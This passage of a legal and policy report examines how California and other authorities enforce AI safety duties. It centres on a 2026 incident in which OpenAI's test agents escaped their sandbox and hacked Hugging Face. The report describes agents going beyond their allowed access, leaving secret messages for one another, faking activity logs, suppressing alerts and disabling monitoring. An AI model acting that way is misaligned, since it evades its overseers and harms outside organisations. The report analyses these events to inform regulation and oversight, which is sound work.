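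OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

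OpenAI's reading may be what it originally meant, but the timing of the clarification is awkward. If the safety report changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the revised framework with a justification. If the report only explained the framework, a court would have to interpret an ambiguous promise that OpenAI wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. They also tend to interpret laws narrowly when those laws impose penalties, which would help OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exemption would be less useful to OpenAI because it covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework.

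The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, it had not announced a case about GPT-5.3-Codex. It may still be investigating, or it may have decided that an ambiguous sentence was a poor basis for the first case under a new law.

The complaint shows how much outsiders can do when a company has to publish its promises. The Midas Project made its allegation within days by comparing public documents, much as Jonathan Mayer had compared Google's cookies with its help page. But Mayer could observe the forbidden conduct itself, while nobody outside OpenAI could determine how autonomous the model was or which safeguards the company had used internally. The release also had no known victims, and a newspaper reader would have found the dispute hard to follow.

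### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Agents running on the models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

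About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when Hugging Face contacted it days later, and it announced the incident on 21 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

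OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigate what the agents had done. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour, but a regulator would mainly want to know what the company knew in May and why testing continued.

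### Why did SB 53 not require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Most of the law's definition did not apply, because the agents had not killed or injured anyone and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to dismiss. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation *designed to elicit it*, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked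 parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and that models able to coordinate such an attack had shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings. In September a spokesperson for his office still defended a narrow reading, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the deception category. A developer that decides not to report a similar incident can now cite the office's position as evidence of good faith.

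Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, thought the vetoed one, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That seems likely, because the bill would have treated a model's autonomous behaviour as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, was more worried about the existing law, and said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

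OpenAI also asked for a stricter law, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but thought such safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI's proposal would fill the gap that the incident had exposed, whatever the company's motives.

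### California's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The lawsuit came four months after the incident, which is quick for privacy enforcement. It is mainly about how a developer tests models before releasing them, unlike Florida's earlier suit, which is mainly about a chatbot and its marketing.

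The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Its caption cites two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state stop activities that interfere with rights the public shares.

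The caption does not cite SB 53, and press accounts of the suit mention only the two general laws. SB 53 could still play a part because the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on a violation of almost any other statute. The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a violation of SB 53's central duty. But breaking those policies would not violate that duty unless they were part of the published framework.

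Bonta had reasons to rely on the UCL. SB 53's ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and an attack on one company might not involve either. The UCL covers any business practice and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exemption. It also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

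#### The statements California calls misleading

The state's argument is that OpenAI described its testing as much safer than it was:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It tested models in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and agents reached the internet |
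| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and continued testing despite evidence that its defences were insufficient |

The claim about constant oversight is probably the best one for the state to challenge. If OpenAI said it in those terms, the state can test it against staff schedules, alerts and logs, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI learning about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. The claim about appropriate safeguards is harder to challenge, because OpenAI can argue that a hacking test needs a model without its usual filters, and that other precautions were appropriate at the time. The exact wording will matter a great deal, because a statement that OpenAI *designs* its sandboxes to contain models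 could be true even though one failed.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's later publications (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support the state's argument that the danger continues and that a court should order changes, but because they came after the attack, they do not prove that OpenAI knew its earlier statements were false.

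#### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Some of the known incidents also involved outside organisations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases at the software repository RubyGems, the German website DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, and Australian government websites from which agents took data. OpenAI had warned dozens of other organisations that agents had entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords.

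The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because a "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction for a few minutes to an attack on another company, and the state says OpenAI would not provide detailed information about all of the incidents. The number is still striking because the state learned it only by opening an investigation after an incident that the victim had already detected, not through SB 53's reporting system.

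#### The dispute over the subpoenas

California says that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

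Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can attend meetings and volunteer a damaging number while withholding the documents behind it. OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons for some redactions. Detailed records of the attacks could help other hackers, and some of the information belongs to the organisations whose systems the agents entered. But state lawyers cannot tell whether security justifies a redaction if they cannot see the records.

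The lawsuit now lets California use discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A judge can examine disputed documents privately and decide which redactions to allow. The evidence may be more valuable to the state than any penalty. Twitter's misuse of phone numbers stayed hidden for six years while the company was under an FTC order. The records that could show what happened in this case would include internal alerts from May and June.

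#### What the state wants

California is asking for orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

As with SB 53, the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. But under the UCL, courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At $1,250 per violation, that implies roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI's statements about testing were not addressed to each customer in the way a medical brochure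 is, so a penalty near the top of the possible range seems unlikely.

The orders are likely to matter more than the money. A judge would need to specify what OpenAI must do, because a requirement for "adequate safeguards" would be as hard to enforce as the one for a "reasonable" security programme in the LabMD case. OpenAI has already said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A settlement could make those measures binding at little extra cost to the company, with an outside assessor to check them.

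#### OpenAI's answer and likely defences

OpenAI first responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

A developer cannot defend itself against a deception claim by showing that other developers have the same problem. If OpenAI told the public that it had constant oversight and it did not, it does not matter whether Anthropic or Meta had better oversight. The argument could help OpenAI more against the unfairness claim, since a court might hesitate to call a practice unfair if no developer knows how to avoid it. Bonta's reply is that a company should not run the test until it knows how. At a press conference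 described in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies may not test without proper safeguards if the products can hurt people.

OpenAI will probably also argue that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that ordinary customers did not care how it ran internal experiments. The second argument is weaker in a California case than in an FTC case. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending working conditions in its factories were commercial speech that the UCL could regulate. Nike had been answering critics, and factory conditions did not affect how well its shoes worked. OpenAI's statements about testing are at least as close to its business. The state also does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive or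 that any customer lost money.

OpenAI could also base a defence on SB 53, though it should fail against most of the case. California courts will not use the UCL to punish conduct that another statute clearly permits. OpenAI could say that the legislature considered the risks of frontier models in 2025 and chose narrow duties, and that state officials found it had no duty to report this incident. But the lack of a duty to report an intrusion does not permit a company to cause one, or to make misleading statements about its precautions. The defence might still limit any order requiring OpenAI to report incidents beyond those SB 53 covers.

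The nuisance claim is the least certain. OpenAI can argue that Hugging Face is a private company with its own legal remedies, that the attack is over, and that fear of future attacks does not interfere with a public right. California will answer that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is exposed, and that dozens of incidents amount to a continuing danger. The state's best precedent is probably its lead paint litigation, in which courts held manufacturers responsible for promoting the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. That case began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019, a discouraging pace for a problem that changes every few months.

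### A private suit under the same law

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups published their own complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the UCL and seeks court orders but no money. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police, and an attempt by agents to hack a university's digital library.

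The nonprofits base their central argument on the companies' own warnings, whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a statement in an Anthropic securities filing that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. They argue that developers who believe these things and continue anyway are acting unfairly.

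This case faces an obstacle that Bonta's does not. Since 2004, private parties suing under the UCL have had to show that they lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet this test if it diverted staff and resources to deal with the defendant's conduct, but a judge may doubt that general campaigning about AI is enough. The judge would also have to define "safe enough" for an entire industry in the orders.

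The two suits show that lawyers can use both developers' reassurances and their warnings against them, which gives developers another reason to publish less.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California already had a safety agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. Attorney General Bonta supervises charities in California and could have challenged the change in court. KQED reports that the restructuring was tied to an agreement with him.

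In that memorandum of understanding, OpenAI accepted terms about who makes safety decisions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

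These terms are stronger than what any attorney general could obtain under SB 53, and Bonta got them without alleging a violation, because OpenAI needed his cooperation. The FTC had no such leverage over Google or Facebook before their first privacy cases. But the terms mostly regulate how OpenAI makes decisions, so a breach would be hard to prove. For example, a director who approved a risky test to beat a competitor would be unlikely to record that motive.

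The committee's most specific power, to stop a release, also could not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were running on experimental models in a test. The committee's general oversight of development is more relevant. Bonta could ask whether anyone told its members about the irregular activity in May, and what they did about it. Because the foundation is a defendant, he can seek its records in the lawsuit as well as through his authority over charities.

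### The AI Office's first months

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the intrusion. It has moved more cautiously than California. By early December it had not publicly charged or fined any provider, and had gone no further than the August requests for information and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

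On paper, European incident reporting is better suited to an event like this one. OpenAI has signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which commits developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, normally within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market. One of the models in the July test was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, but another was still experimental. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover a test of unreleased software in California, while the Commission could answer that the Code covers risks throughout a model's development.

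The Office also has a better remedy for incomplete answers. A provider that ignores a formal request for information, or gives a misleading or incomplete reply, can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main duties. If OpenAI replied to a request with blog posts and heavily redacted messages, as California says it did with the subpoenas, the Commission could fine it for that reply without first proving that its tests were unsafe.

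## What has made neglected duties enforceable?

In the late 2000s, Illinois and Texas passed laws requiring companies to tell people and get their consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. For years hardly anyone enforced either law. Meta has since agreed to pay more than $2 billion under the two laws over a single Facebook feature, although neither state had made the basic duty stricter.

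### Illinois: private lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has no public enforcer. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees.

Few people used this right until 2015, when Facebook users sued over Tag Suggestions, which recognised faces in photographs and proposed names for them. Users could see the feature at work and knew they had never signed a consent form. In January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, and it raised this to $650 million after the judge doubted it was enough. The court gave final approval in February 2021, almost six years after the first suit. That November Facebook said it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons.

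A 2019 ruling in another case had made these suits much easier to bring. A theme park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Lawyers went on to file well over a thousand biometric suits in Illinois. The airline passengers who sued over broken privacy policies in the early 2000s had failed mainly because they could not show a loss.

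Private plaintiffs also succeeded against Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that ignored its European fines. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois law, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

But many of the suits were against ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that claims from about 9,500 employees could cost it more than $17 billion. The court suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and in August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery. Under that limit, White Castle would have owed at most $47.5 million (9,500 × $5,000). Some companies had already avoided the risk by leaving Illinois or keeping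 products out of the state, as Sony did with its robot dog Aibo.

### Texas: an attorney general uses an old law

Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law of 2009, which allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No attorney general used it until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over the same photo-tagging feature. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

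By the time Paxton sued, the Illinois plaintiffs had spent years establishing how Facebook's system worked, and the company had shown it would pay a large sum to avoid a trial. Texas also hired private law firms to do much of the work, including Keller Postman, three of whose lawyers later signed Florida's complaint against OpenAI. These explanations are plausible but hard to separate from politics, since Paxton was also looking for cases against large technology companies.

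Facebook had switched off the feature three months before Texas sued, so the delayed settlement punished the company for something it had already stopped doing. A penalty that arrives 15 years after a law takes effect can still deter other companies, but this one did nothing for the people whose faces Facebook had scanned in the meantime.

### New Mexico and Alabama: claims about safety

State attorneys general have also used much older and more general consumer laws against social media companies. These cases are closer to AI safety because they concern what a company said about the safety of its product.

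| Case | Main claims | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, child safety (filed December 2023) | Meta misrepresented how safe its platforms were for children, and the platforms were a public nuisance | $375 million penalty, March 2026; $567 million and a five-year order, August 2026 | Meta says it will appeal |
| New Mexico v. Meta, privacy (filed 2021) | Meta misled Facebook users about who could see their data and how it handled hate speech and misinformation | $25 billion penalty, October 2026 | Meta expected to appeal |
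| Alabama v. TikTok (filed 2025) | TikTok's addictive features harmed children, and the company misled users about safety | At least $100 million and limits on teenagers' use, September 2026 | Settled just before trial |

The main legal obstacle was Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. New Mexico avoided it by suing Meta over the company's own statements and design choices (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). An AI developer's description of its safety tests is also its own speech, so Section 230 should not shield the developer from liability for that description.

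New Mexico's investigators ran an undercover operation instead of waiting for complaints, and it became the foundation of the state's child safety case against Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The lawsuit then gave the state access to internal documents. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes a 2019 Meta document reporting that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A private firm, Motley Rice, also helped the state.

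Meta's two cases show how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. Both were brought under the same act, which sets a maximum of $5,000 per violation. In the child safety case, the judge told jurors to count people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They found 75,000 violations. In the privacy case, the jury multiplied 26 misleading statements by their potential audience in the state and found more than 43 million violations (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

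The second method produced a maximum of almost $219.5 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion. Legal experts still expect an appeals court to reduce that further. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the weakest point was counting violations without proof that a particular person had seen or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman, another law professor, thought there had been a lot of duplicate counting.

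The choice of method could decide whether a penalty over an AI developer's claims about testing matters at all. Millions of people may have been able to read that a company keeps its experiments under constant oversight, but very few will have chosen a chatbot for that reason.

Meta's appeal in the privacy case could take three or four years, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). But the judgment accrues 15% simple interest a year until Meta pays, which would add $15 billion over four years. That gives Meta much more reason to hurry than companies appealing Irish privacy fines have.

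These awards are also large because New Mexico was willing to go to trial. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 other states and two territories, an average of about $9.6 million each. New Mexico, with about 2.1 million people, won $942 million in the child safety case alone, although it may lose some or all of that on appeal. The $942 million equals only about two days of Meta's revenue.

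The orders may therefore matter more. Judge Bryan Biedscheid's five-year decree in the child safety case limits how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram each month and restricts adults' contact with them. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the decree also requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots. A state court has imposed a binding duty on a company to control how its AI product behaves, in a case mostly about social media. Of the $567 million, $420 million will pay for treatment of young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026).

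Biedscheid compared the harm from Meta's platforms to a factory's pollution, which spreads beyond the factory. Other states can cite this reasoning, and it should encourage California in its nuisance claim against OpenAI. But he had heard three weeks of evidence about nuisance, including hospital shortages and rising rates of depression and suicide among the state's teenagers, and California has no comparable evidence for a break-in at one technology company.

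Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* describes Alabama's claims as a mix of harm to children and misleading statements about safety. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists terms including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, no use between midnight and 6 a.m., and private accounts by default. Alabama can receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements in time. The first $100 million was due within 45 days, according to *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026* (Everett, 2026).

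These cases have also influenced federal policy. Loeb & Loeb notes that the FTC's plan for children's cases closely follows the social media cases in New Mexico and California. A state that wins on a new legal theory may make it safer for a more cautious agency to try it.

All of these duties were easy to explain to a jury, and the people affected could be identified. Lawyers could expect a large award, which attracted firms with the money and staff to litigate for years. When a frontier developer skips a test for biological risks, lawyers have no easily explained case, no identifiable victims and no large award to expect unless something goes wrong. An authority would have to check for that kind of breach without waiting for a complaint.

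### What bank examiners find and miss

Bank supervision is the best-documented American example of this approach. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for small, healthy ones. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them permanently. Examiners can read internal records without suspecting a violation, and can order a bank to correct a weakness before anyone loses money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges them fees to cover its costs.

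These powers did not prevent the scandal at Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017 an internal OCC review found that the agency's examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The review found no evidence that the examiners had investigated the cause. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the city attorney of Los Angeles sued in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators.

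Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank failed in a different way, because examiners had found many of the bank's problems. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. Examination findings are confidential by law, so depositors could not see the warnings or press the bank to act on them.

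Access to the records was not enough in either case. Wells Fargo's examiners did not follow up on what they had heard, and Silicon Valley Bank's were slow to turn their findings into orders. These two failures do not show that inspection is ineffective, since nobody hears about the weaknesses that banks quietly correct.

### Evaluators inside AI developers

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed similar inspections of AI developers to California's legislature on 7 December 2026. Her bill, AB 1, described in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would strengthen SB 53. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of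 Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill lowers SB 53's computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is formally co-sponsoring the bill, something it does for only a handful of bills a year. The New Mexico cases suggest that an attorney general's willingness to fight matters a great deal, so Bonta's support is a good sign that his office would use the new powers.

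The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Evaluators with access to internal records could check what outsiders cannot, such as whether a developer ran a test as described or ignored an alert. Having the state assign these evaluators would also remove a conflict of interest. Google and Facebook chose the assessors who reviewed them under their FTC orders, and COPPA's certifiers compete for the business of the companies they certify.

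State assignment does not entirely prevent capture, because evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of which risks are acceptable, or may hope to work there. The pool of experts is also small. For example, since working on the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before joining one would help, though both rules would make the posts harder to fill.

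The direct cost of evaluators looks modest. Ten at each of five developers, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $25 million a year, or 0.25% of the revenue of one company that takes in $10 billion. Delay could cost far more if evaluators held up a release. The lower thresholds could also cover companies that spend heavily on research but have little revenue. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects critics to call it a gift to the leading developers. He replies that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

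Evaluators may see model weights, unpublished research or a working method for getting a model to help with an attack, and each extra person with access is another target for spies and thieves. To reduce the risk of leaks, evaluators could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. They would rarely need a copy of the weights to check whether a test took place.

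Experience with banks suggests two more precautions that are at least as important. The law should set a deadline for correcting each serious problem the evaluator finds, and require the evaluator to refer the problem to the attorney general if the company misses the deadline. It should also require a public summary, so that an official who ignores a warning has to explain why.

### Whistleblowers

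Employees can reveal that a developer skipped a test even when there is no inspection system. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

But these protections cover only employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The act does not protect a contractor who tests models or a salesperson who learns that a product launched untested.

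But "illusion" is too strong, because an older California law protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the salesperson could probably rely on the older law to report a breach of the company's framework. The gap is widest for contractors, and for employees outside the safety teams who see a serious danger that doesn't break any law. AB 1 would strengthen the protections.

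SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the same formula, a whistleblower would receive nothing for reporting a single violation of SB 53, since the maximum penalty is $1 million. Someone risking a well-paid career would need either a fixed reward or larger penalties.

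Developers can reasonably object that employees may misunderstand what they see or disclose dangerous details. That is a good reason to protect reports to a secure government office more strongly than disclosures to the press, but not a strong one for excluding contractors, who may know as much about a test as employees do. The officials who receive the reports also need time to investigate them, as the 700 Wells Fargo complaints show.

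### Wider incident reports

AB 1 would expand the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have to report within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

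A wider definition would help enforcement by giving officials evidence they now get only after a victim or a journalist comes forward. It would also create a duty with a deadline, and a late report is easy to prove, as it was in Ireland's case against the University of Limerick.

Critics will likely object that officials would receive too many trivial reports to handle. Judging by OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, the number of reports from a handful of companies would probably be manageable, but it could rise quickly as developers run more agents. Reports written within a day will also contain mistakes, so lawmakers could require a short first notice followed by a full account, and allow corrections without penalty. Developers may also look less hard for incidents if every report can become evidence against them. Reducing penalties for companies that report promptly would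 weaken this incentive, provided that the penalty for concealment is much larger.

A state office holding detailed accounts of how AI agents escaped would be attractive to hackers, so the first notice should not include working attack methods.

### Larger penalties and private suits

Raising SB 53's $1 million maximum is the simplest reform, and would bring in more money for each breach that officials prove. The method of counting breaches matters too, because in Illinois and New Mexico it produced possible totals that judges or legislators considered absurd and cut. A penalty based on a share of turnover, as in the EU, would be more predictable and harder to attack as an excessive fine. California could also set a smaller amount for each day a breach continues, which would settle how to count breaches when a company ignores its framework for a year.

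Private suits would help most where AI has harmed an identifiable victim. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without showing that the developer had lied, and its losses would give it a reason to sue. California rejected some proposals to strengthen SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away liability provisions and that industry lobbying weakened the act.

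A private right to sue over a skipped test is much harder to design. Illinois could let each person whose face a company scanned claim $1,000, but a developer that fails to test for biological risks has wronged nobody in particular. If every user could claim a fixed sum, lawyers would have an incentive to search safety frameworks for technical breaches and demand settlements, as many did with fingerprint clocks, and developers would respond by promising less. A narrower option would let an employee or a public-interest group ask a court to order the missing test, with legal fees if they win but no damages. Lawyers would then gain little from trivial cases, but far fewer of the law firms that made the biometric laws effective would probably take part.

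## Which AI safety obligations will be enforced, and which will stay symbolic?

By the end of 2028, at least one large AI developer will probably be under a binding order over what it told the public about safety or how its chatbot interacts with children. Authorities are much less likely to punish a developer for weak safety tests, poorly protected model weights or a broken promise to pause.

These expectations rest on the hypothesis that regulators punish a gap between what a company said and what it visibly did, usually after some harm, and seldom judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. This hypothesis fits most of the privacy record but only partly fits the AI cases. The biggest exception so far is California's suit against OpenAI, which challenges the company's precautions as well as its statements.

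### The forecast

The table gives the probability that, between early December 2026 and the end of 2028, an authority or court will sanction a large frontier developer, or impose a binding order on it, for breaching each duty. The probabilities are this report's own judgement. Court-enforceable settlements and temporary injunctions count, even if the company appeals or denies wrongdoing. Requests for information and informal promises do not count, nor do cases mainly about other products, such as the one that led to the New Mexico decree restricting Meta's chatbots.

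| Duty | Closest privacy duty | Likeliest enforcer and route | Probability | Main reason | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect children who use chatbots | Parental consent under COPPA | State attorneys general, under consumer law | 80–90% | Identifiable victims and chat transcripts | The pending state suits produce no order by the end of 2028 |
| Make truthful safety claims about products | Truthful privacy policies | State attorneys general, under consumer law | 75–85% | Eleven states are already suing OpenAI | Courts dismiss most of the claims as puffery |
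| Safeguard models used only inside the company | Security of internal systems | California, under its Unfair Competition Law | 35–55% | An outside victim exposed the failure | A court dismisses California's case before discovery |
| Follow the published safety framework | Following a posted privacy policy | California, under SB 53 | 15–35% | Vague promises, and evidence held by the company | Two separate sanctions by the end of 2027 |
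| Report incidents on time | 72-hour notice of a data breach | European Commission, under the AI Act | 10–30% | US laws cover few incidents | A fine for a late report during 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework | Posting a privacy policy | California, under SB 53 | 5–15% | Nearly every developer will comply | A large developer publishes nothing for a year and no authority acts |
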